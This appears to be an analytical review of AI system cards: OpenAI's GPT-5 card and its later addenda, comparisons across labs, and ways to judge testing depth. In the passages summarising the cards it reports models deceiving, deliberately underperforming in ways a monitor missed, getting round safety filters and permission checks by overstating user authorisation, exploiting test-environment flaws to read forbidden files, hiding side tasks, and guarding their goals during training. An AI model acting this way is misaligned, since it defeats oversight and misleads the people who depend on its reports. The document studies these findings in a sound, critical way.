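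OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so a moderate effect remains possible. The study's one hour is also far shorter than the weeks of persistent effort that OpenAI itself considers the main danger. Experts who tested ChatGPT agent had warned that the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to keep going. The study is therefore weak evidence that people could not gradually gather dangerous information from GPT-5.

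### What is thin or missing

The card is hard to judge on its own because important parts are elsewhere. OpenAI summarises its two misuse scenarios in a few lines and refers readers to the ChatGPT agent card for the full threat model, which describes who might cause harm and the steps they would need to take. This avoids repetition, but a reader who has only the GPT-5 card cannot check whether the safeguards cover the right steps.

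The accuracy figures for the topic filter and the reasoning monitor also come unchanged from the July card. OpenAI says it did not test them again because it was using the same filters. But the filters were now classifying answers from a different model, which might phrase dangerous information differently. The new red teaming partly makes up for this, since it tested the filters and the new model together.

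OpenAI based its final decision on an internal Safeguards Report, and the card contains only a public summary of it. The company left out details that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold some of the report. As a result, outsiders can't see the full evidence that persuaded the Safety Advisory Group to call the safeguards sufficient.

The card is especially general about how OpenAI protects the model from theft. It mentions access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but contains no test results. Most of the wording repeats the July card. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that card, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to meet its own security standard for High models. The GPT-5 card also omits this information.

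The GPT-5 system card gives no internal staffing figures, so readers cannot learn how many OpenAI employees designed the tests, read the results or built the safeguards, or how long they had. It does include counts of outside testers, Microsoft's experts, and the scientists who took the biology tests for comparison. OpenAI says its Preparedness team developed two tests and mentions "our in-house cybersecurity expert", who judged how hard the practice break-ins were.

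### How the card changed after August 2025

OpenAI began adding to the card within six weeks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published on 15 September, covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming.

The most revealing addition came on 27 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is about conversations with people in distress, the weakness that Microsoft had pointed out before the release. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. It now had two new tests, one for users showing signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It ran both on the August model as well as the updated one:

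| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |

The figures are the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not mean that the August model failed most people in distress. The default model still had a serious weakness at release, and no score in the August card would have revealed it. The update slightly raised the model's rate of false answers on SimpleQA, from 49% to 52%.

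OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both tests, though still better than the August one. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. The addendum covers severe dangers in one paragraph. OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology and saw no plausible chance that they would reach High in the other two categories.

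A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and reported full tests for severe dangers. OpenAI's monitor detected deception in 1.6% of the new model's responses in real use, slightly less than for GPT-5. But the model was more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required it to answer with only a number. Apollo concluded that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming.

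OpenAI still described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" in biology. Its score on the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge fell because it refused more questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score was 83.33%, above the experts' score of 80%, which no earlier model had beaten.

Cybersecurity results changed faster. GPT-5.2 passed six of nine simulated break-ins, while gpt-5-thinking had solved none of five without hints. In tests by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), the success rate for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 35% to 83%, though part of that increase may be because Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per challenge instead of 50. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2 below High, but the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March 2026, seven months after the August card, reports OpenAI's first use of High cybersecurity safeguards on a general-purpose model.

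In a follow-up evaluation, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR considered this a low-risk step up from GPT-5, as it had predicted. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of that evaluation because METR had received confidential information.

On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the release, OpenAI added a section on gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought to the original card. OpenAI used 13 tests to measure how easily a monitor can work out what the model is doing by reading its reasoning, and found that this was easier with gpt-5-thinking than with o3. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions. The section also reports that gpt-5-thinking was bad at changing how it reasons when a user tells it to. This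 is good for monitoring, because a model that could do so might also be able to hide its intentions.

OpenAI added the same kind of section to the GPT-5.2 card that day and reported that the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. In some tests of whether the model would underperform on purpose, it wrote that it should not use a hint but was still more likely to choose a wrong answer, and the monitor missed this.

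OpenAI dated both additions, but the GPT-5 card still has 7 August 2025 at the top. OpenAI did not have the evidence in the new section before the release, because the tests come from research published after GPT-5 came out.

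## How long are system cards, and how do companies differ?

System cards range from a few pages to more than 300, and some models have no card. A card's length is a poor measure of how much testing a company did, because each company divides its results differently among cards, addenda and separate reports.

### How long are the cards?

Anthropic's June 2026 card, the longest in this table, has about twice as many words as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

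| Document | Date | Pages | Words | When it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 card | March 2023 | 60 | — | With the model |
| Claude 3.5 card | June 2024 | 6 | — | With the model |
| Claude Opus 4 card | May 2025 | At least 103 | — | With the model |
| GPT-5 card | 7 August 2025 | About 70 | 20,000 | With the model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | 9 June 2026 | 319 | 83,000 | With the model |
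| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | 1 September 2026 | 212 | 62,000 | With the model |
| GPT-6 Astra card | 3 September 2026 | About 135 | 40,000 | With the model |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | October 2026 | More than 90 | — | Within a month of the announcement |

The word counts are estimates, calculated by dividing the number of characters in each card's text by 6.25, the average number of characters per word in the GPT-5 card. They leave out charts and some tables, so the real totals are a little higher. A dash means only a page count is available. The page counts for GPT-5 and Astra are estimated from OpenAI's web text at 290 words a page, the average for the September Claude card. The GPT-5 count includes the section OpenAI added in April 2026, and the Astra count includes the appendices OpenAI had added by 20 October.

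The figure for Claude Opus 4 is a minimum because it comes from a page reference, not a full page count. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, refers to pages 88 to 103 of that card.

Anthropic's system cards have grown very quickly, though not steadily. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment, while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200. The Mythos Preview card covered many more subjects, including honesty, attempts to evade oversight and a psychologist's analysis of the model. But the September 2026 card is a third shorter than the June one, although it describes a more capable model.

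### What makes a card longer or shorter?

Much of a long card may have little to do with danger. The September Claude card has 40 pages on what the model is good at, such as coding, mathematics and organic chemistry. Its appendix includes about two pages of websites that Anthropic blocked during a benchmark so the model could not look up the answers.

Companies also repeat material from earlier cards. The GPT-5 and Astra cards, published 13 months apart, use almost the same words to describe how OpenAI's reasoning models learn. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of Anthropic's November card and earlier versions. Repetition helps people who read only one card, but it doesn't show that a company has done new work.

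Some additions make a card more useful. On 9 September, OpenAI added excerpts from Astra's chain of thought to a section on "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test will be graded or monitored. In some excerpts, OpenAI judged that the model had acted on this reasoning in a way that undermined the test, while it flagged others only for the reasoning itself. Readers can use the excerpts to judge whether these labels make sense, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone. The GPT-5 card's appendix is useful in a similar way because it includes the instructions OpenAI gave to a grading model.

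A card can also become shorter without the company testing less. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection from the Astra card because recent models passed them almost every time. Google DeepMind saves space by referring readers to earlier cards. For example, the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses.

### Count all the documents for a release

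Google DeepMind is the clearest example of why reading only one document can mislead. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers essentials such as the training data, distribution and intended uses. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how the company chose the scenarios in which the model might help someone build a weapon. The company used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement, and it acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain.

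Anthropic divides its material between system cards and risk reports. It says in its June card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), that it does not necessarily write a new risk report for each model. Instead, each system card describes how the new model changes the most recent assessment. Readers therefore also need the August risk report to follow the argument in the September card.

OpenAI's material on GPT-6 is more scattered. The Astra card now has appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. OpenAI also lists a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber, addenda for GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and two October updates on Sol and Luna.

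Adding up every page would overcount, because some documents overlap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra, for example, repeats text from the opening of the system card. A fair count includes each piece of evidence once and leaves out material about other models.

A comparison of length also needs to cover the same subjects in each card. Without its appendix and its pages on capabilities and model welfare, the September Claude card would have 138 pages, or roughly 40,000 words. That is about the length of the Astra card, although Astra's total includes its appendices on other products. Most of the apparent difference in length between the two companies' September cards comes from what each company chose to include.

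### What do the 2026 Claude cards contain?

The September card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Its 212 pages divide as follows:

| Part | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 13 | Findings, training, outside testing |
| Responsible Scaling Policy tests | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, AI research, risk from misalignment |
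| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks on the safeguards |
| Everyday safeguards | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agent safety | 13 | Misuse of AI agents, prompt injection |
| Alignment | 49 | Deception, reward hacking, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | Interviews with the model, its preferences and signs of distress |
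| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks for coding, science and office work |
| Appendix | 7 | Interview questions, blocked websites |

In the scaling-policy tests, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the next threshold, which is about replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

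Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable's filters, so they still block some harmless work, though less than the June version did at launch.

In the everyday results, the model gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website.

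In a test of agents, Anthropic measured whether a helpful-only version of its model could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range for Anthropic's second level of harmful manipulation, a warning level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.

The alignment part is the longest and includes some unflattering findings. During internal use, the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such cases in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have had access to. The model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was unusually good at controlling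 its written reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, which Anthropic treated as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Model welfare is about whether an AI system has interests of its own that people could harm. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and found its answers mildly positive. The most frequent concern in those answers was that they might be positive only because of the model's training. That is a good reason to give them little weight, and they are not evidence about the model's danger to people.

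The November card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has the same main parts. According to Mowshowitz's review, it covers impossible tasks, escapes from test environments and harmful content published to public software libraries. It also includes a test for "goal guarding", which is when a model behaves strategically during training to protect its existing goals.

The November card also reports two exercises in which people used the model on hard scientific problems. In one, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In the other, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

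These numbers are striking, but they are based on people's estimates of how they would have managed alone. The results were also limited in quality, and no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the card, the model still overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work.

### How do other companies' cards compare?

OpenAI's Astra card covers many of the same dangers. Unlike the GPT-5 card, it also has a section on how OpenAI used the model inside the company before release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tested its alignment before internal use, and restricted access at first.

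The alignment evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to real work than an invented scenario, but they come from one company's engineers and may not represent what customers do.

OpenAI also tested Astra on six subjects that matter for teenagers, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

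Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon is easier to compare with Anthropic's September card because both have page numbers. These counts come from their contents lists:

| Danger | Claude Fable 5.1 card | Gemini 4 Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 16 pages | 12 pages, including nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 14 pages | 7 pages |
| Manipulation or influence campaigns | 2 pages | 15 pages |
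| Alignment, loss of control and AI research | 61 pages | At least 30 pages |

The gap in cybersecurity page counts is mostly due to layout. Anthropic's 14 pages include tests of the safeguards, which Google DeepMind puts in another section. Without those tests, each company has about seven pages.

Companies' system cards differ in how they cover manipulation. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes harmful manipulation among its severe dangers, so its testers have to assess it against a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of severe dangers in 2025. The contents of a system card therefore depend as much on the company's framework as on its testers.

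#### xAI and Meta

xAI organises its cards by behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has one part on the potential for abuse, one on "concerning propensities", and one on knowledge that could serve both good and harmful ends. xAI ran all its tests on a near-final version of the model. Anthropic tests final versions unless it states otherwise. The difference may be small, but late changes to a model can alter its behaviour, so a reader should know which version produced a score.

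Fortune reported in April 2025 that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and detailed as Google's short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI safety experts criticised both. Meta has since changed its approach and published a dedicated Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark.

#### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They are usually released with a model card on Hugging Face, which is often closer to a user manual than to a system card.

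*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% of the models had fields specifically about safety. Cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to contain few safety terms, while those from Meta and Google contained more. Cards for DeepSeek's models varied widely. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

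This study counted words, so it can't show how well developers tested their models. A developer could mention biological weapons ten times without running any tests. But Chae and colleagues also found that many safety sections give only general warnings, for example that a model may produce harmful content, and leave out how developers tested the model.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison is more direct evidence. It found no reported biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek R1 and more than ten for Claude Opus 4, including comparisons with human experts and other AI models. DeepSeek may have run tests it did not publish, and its practice may have changed since.

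The missing results matter more for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can add a filter or ban an account after release. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer has little control over how they use or modify it, so tests before release are the best chance to find a serious problem.

### Which cards came late or not at all?

Several companies released important models without a card in 2025, and there were still gaps in 2026.

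| Model | Release | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April 2025, fuller report by July |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish a safety report |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2026 | No formal card, according to one outside list |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | No entry in Google's list of cards on 23 November |

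Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and published a model card about three weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager", Fortune reported. Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and further reports on dangerous capabilities. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covered the 2.5 models and the earlier 2.0 versions.

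Publishing one report per model family avoids repetition, but the expert pointed out that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. If the company tests only the original, it may miss a danger in the adapted version, and if it publishes only the original's results, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the adapted version.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" and pointed to its reasoning models, such as o3. A less capable model is less likely to bring new severe dangers, so a shorter card would be sensible. But this is a weak reason for having no card, because millions of people may use a model that is not a company's best, and less capable models can also cause everyday problems such as bad advice on self-harm.

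xAI's Grok 4 card is dated about six weeks after the model's release. That is the date of the last update, so an earlier version may have existed.

By 2026 the largest companies usually published documentation with each major model. Anthropic and OpenAI issued cards with their September releases. Google DeepMind lists separate cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, though the expert had feared it would publish only one document per family.

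System cards still did not cover every model. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a list of model documents kept by an AI platform, includes no formal card for Grok 4.20 and gives the Grok 4.1 card as the closest substitute. An outside list can miss a document, so this is a reason to ask xAI whether a card exists.

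Google's two Gemini 4 releases also differed. Google at first limited Argon to security experts and chosen partners, according to the Hebrew-language article *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (גינזבורג, 2026). The list gives 13 October as the date of its latest model card. A limited release leaves time to finish the documents before the public can use the model.

*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. Thirteen days later, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still had no entry for it. Google may have published a card elsewhere or considered Carbon covered by Argon's documents.

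### What does length show?

Six pages are too few to report the methods, scores and expert comparisons for a dozen dangerous capabilities, though a company that publishes so little may still have done the tests. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but for three weeks outsiders had no evidence of this beyond Google's statement.

A long card is weak evidence of thorough work. The Claude Opus 4 card had 16 pages on biological, chemical and similar weapons, and the Fable 5.1 card has 16 on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's cards became much longer in between, but the growth came from other subjects. The tests in the newer 16 pages could be better or worse than before, and a reader would have to read them to find out.

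The longest cards don't always get the best marks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published a month after Anthropic's 319-page card, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and varied outside testers.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes judging a system card by whether a reader can follow its argument from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. This is a better standard than length, because a ten-page report on one danger can meet it when a card with 40 pages of benchmark charts does not.

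Length is most useful for comparing successive cards from the same company. If a section on cyberattacks shrinks from 14 pages to three, the company may have moved the results to another report, retired an easy test, or stopped testing something. OpenAI explained why it dropped its two prompt injection tests. When a company doesn't explain why a section shrank, there is more reason for suspicion than when its cards have always been short.

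## How can a reader judge the depth of a card?

A good system card gives readers enough detail to disagree with it. To check this, choose one safety claim, such as "this model would not help a novice make a weapon", and ask seven questions about the tests behind it:

1. **Threat:** Who might cause harm, and which step would the model help with?
2. **Version:** Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were on?
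3. **Elicitation:** How hard did they try to draw out its full ability?
4. **Baseline:** How well do people do on the same test?
5. **Uncertainty:** How much could the score change by chance?
6. **Testers:** Who ran the test, and who chose and paid them?
7. **Decision:** What result would have changed what the company did?

Published reporting standards describe what a full answer to each of these questions looks like. The most detailed is STREAM, which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

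STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the design and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting a higher standard. On the uncertainty criterion, for example, a report gets half a point for giving a confidence interval or something similar, and a full point if it also states how many times the company ran the test.

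Information counts only if it is in the report itself. If the researchers who created a test published experts' scores in a paper, a company gets no credit for those scores unless it repeats them in its report. A company may leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for a bad test if it gave readers enough information to see that the test was bad. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

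### What did the company test, and on which model?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed cards of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. None of the cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

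All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies could not have followed it because it came out after their cards. But the researchers took reasonable care. For most tests, two of them graded the card separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The system card includes no sample question, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and planning would be much more worrying. Even one question with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

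It also matters which version of the model the company tested. A helpful-only model does not refuse requests, but it sometimes scores lower than the ordinary version. The GPT-5 card includes results from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, whose test about human pathogens gave the ordinary gpt-5-thinking 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. Removing the refusals may have damaged some of the model's knowledge. A company that tested only the helpful-only version could therefore underestimate the danger, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both.

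Settings can also change a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* explains that the company ran everyday safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning setting, because most people use it that way, and tests of dangerous abilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Both choices make sense, but a reader who did not know about them might compare scores that are not comparable.

### How hard did the testers try?

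To meet STREAM's minimum on elicitation, a company must list its methods, including how it prompted the model and which tools it provided. For the full point, it must also give details such as limits on time or output and, if possible, example prompts. Reporting "custom fine-tuning" is not very informative unless the company describes the data and method.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample answers for an imaginary model. In one, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation, and outside specialists spend 120 hours on prompts. STREAM does not strictly require staffing figures like these, but readers would learn much more from them about the effort behind a score than they do from most cards.

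The format of a test can also hide a model's ability. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In this format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably reached its limit, so it didn't show o3's improvement.

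### What would a worrying score look like?

A score means little unless readers know how people do on the same test. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. This comparison showed steady progress, but not whether the model's abilities had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the experts because they had taken the test in a harder format. Even so, a model that roughly matches experts is more concerning than one that is somewhat better than the last Gemini.

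Companies should also decide what a score will mean before they run the test. Otherwise, they can explain away any result. Under STREAM, companies should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores in advance.

An easy test is better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. Suppose science graduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory work. A model that scores 40% almost certainly cannot guide someone through that work. If a model scores 80%, testers would need to test it further to find out whether it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping with a real experiment.

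STREAM also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before the release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. These questions are useful because a company may run good tests but give its experts little time to consider the results.

### Who did the testing?

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for the background to a test, which a company can add to its system card. It covers six subjects:

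- **Who:** the testers' expertise and background
- **What:** the system they tested and the purpose of the test
- **How:** the method, and how to interpret the scores
- **Access:** what they could see and use, and how much time, money and computing power they had
- **Integrity:** how the company chose them and who paid
- **Review:** whether anyone independent checked the work

For each subject, the testers should also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

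Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving between 0 and 2 points for each part of the template. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on stating limitations, averaging 1.30, but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. The low integrity score matters because an assessor that a company pays and that hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle.

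These scores also measure only how thorough the reporting is. A report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why.

The GPT-5 card is fairly good at disclosing how much access outside testers had. OpenAI describes the limits on METR's and Pattern Labs' tests, and says that Apollo Research had limited access to the model's internal reasoning. But the sections on these tests do not mention how OpenAI chose or paid the organisations.

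Some assessors now publish their own rules. SecureBio follows principles based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio has also published reports on models such as GPT-5.5 independently of the developer. A separate report is a good sign because readers can compare it with the company's summary.

### Which details are usually missing?

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a live database of about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. (It is a different project from the EvalCards reporting format of 2025.) The database attaches four kinds of information to a result:

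- **Reproducibility:** whether the source gives the settings needed to repeat the test
- **Completeness:** how much of the recommended documentation exists
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone else reported the result
- **Comparability:** whether different sources used different methods or got different scores

The database also records the exact test behind each score. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is from MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family.

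Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in a database of AI tests lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. These figures are not specific to system cards, but they are a good reason not to compare scores from two companies' cards unless the settings match.

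Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at what developers leave out altogether. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards they read, more than 90% covered technical subjects such as the model's architecture. Their more detailed figures show that about 65% had something on safety tests and 60% on bias. Only interpretability, at about 20%, was clearly below half, although they summarise their chart by saying that safety-critical subjects often appear in fewer than half the cards.

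The more reliable finding is about detail. As in Chae and colleagues' study, many cards mentioned safety tests without describing them in any depth.

Cards are also hard to search because their section names vary. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A reader who cannot find a test under the expected heading should search the whole document before concluding that it is missing.

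### A worked example: TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests in the GPT-5 card, measures whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory work that people usually learn to spot only through experience. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3, which may or may not be a real improvement.

The test itself is well designed. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories. If a procedure came from a published paper, they changed several steps so the model could not rely on memory. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions.

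OpenAI also gave the test to 12 experts with PhDs. It used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for the models.

#### How much is one point worth?

One percentage point on this test is between one and two questions. To see whether that is a meaningful lead, start with the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different set of similar questions. For a model that answers each question once and scores near the threshold, it is:

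√(0.364 × 0.636 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.039, or about 3.9 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it would run from roughly 29% to 44%. A one-point difference is much smaller than that range.

The comparison between the models is somewhat more precise than this because both answered the same questions. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the lead. If there were 20 of these, the standard error of the lead would be √20 ÷ 156, or about 2.9 points, which is still almost three times the lead.

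#### Are there really 156 separate questions?

The calculation above treats all 156 questions as independent, but three questions about the same procedure are not. A model may get all three right or all three wrong, depending on how well it knows that procedure.

If the three answers were perfectly correlated, the test would effectively have only 52 questions, and the standard error would rise to 6.7 points. The true standard error is probably between 3.9 and 6.7 points.

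OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow, especially for small tests. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each question, so they reflect how much the score varies when the model tries the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with different questions. Running the test more often would not solve this, because it would not add any new procedures.

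#### How reliable is the threshold?

With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score. If the expert with that score had been tired or had specialised in a different technique, the threshold could have moved by several points.

The sample may also include too few excellent scientists. If OpenAI had picked 12 experts at random, there would be a 7% chance that none were in the top fifth of all such experts (0.8^12) and about a 27% chance that no more than one was. The 36.4% figure is not a precise boundary between safe and dangerous.

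#### What is missing?

The text of the card leaves out several details about TroubleshootingBench that STREAM asks for:

- a sample question
- whether people or an AI model graded the answers, and how often graders agreed
- how many times each model took the test
- which elicitation methods OpenAI used on this test
- how OpenAI recruited the 12 experts, and whether they could search the internet
- what OpenAI would have done if a model had scored above or below 36.4%

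The missing decision rule is the most serious of these. OpenAI calls the threshold "indicative" but does not say what it indicates. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology mainly to prepare for later models, so this test probably had little effect on the decision.

The result is reasonable evidence that gpt-5-thinking and o3 were similar, but poor evidence that gpt-5-thinking was better. SecureBio ran its own tests ten times each and reached the same conclusion. On its virology test, gpt-5-thinking averaged 41.4% and o3 averaged 42.0%. SecureBio also reported how much the scores varied between runs, which makes its results easier to interpret than the one-point lead OpenAI reported.

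### What do the company scorecards measure?

Few people have time to examine every test this way, and many instead rely on scorecards that rate whole companies. The two best-known scorecards measure different things.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, risks and the effects of a model after release. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

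The average score fell by 17 points in a year, but stricter marking may explain some of the fall. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so that companies could not earn credit for disclosures of little use. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The Stanford team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

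The index is also out of date for judging current models, because it rated OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a wider scope. Its summer edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, chose their own weights and gave each company a grade in each area. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The table shows three of the six areas.

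| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
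| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

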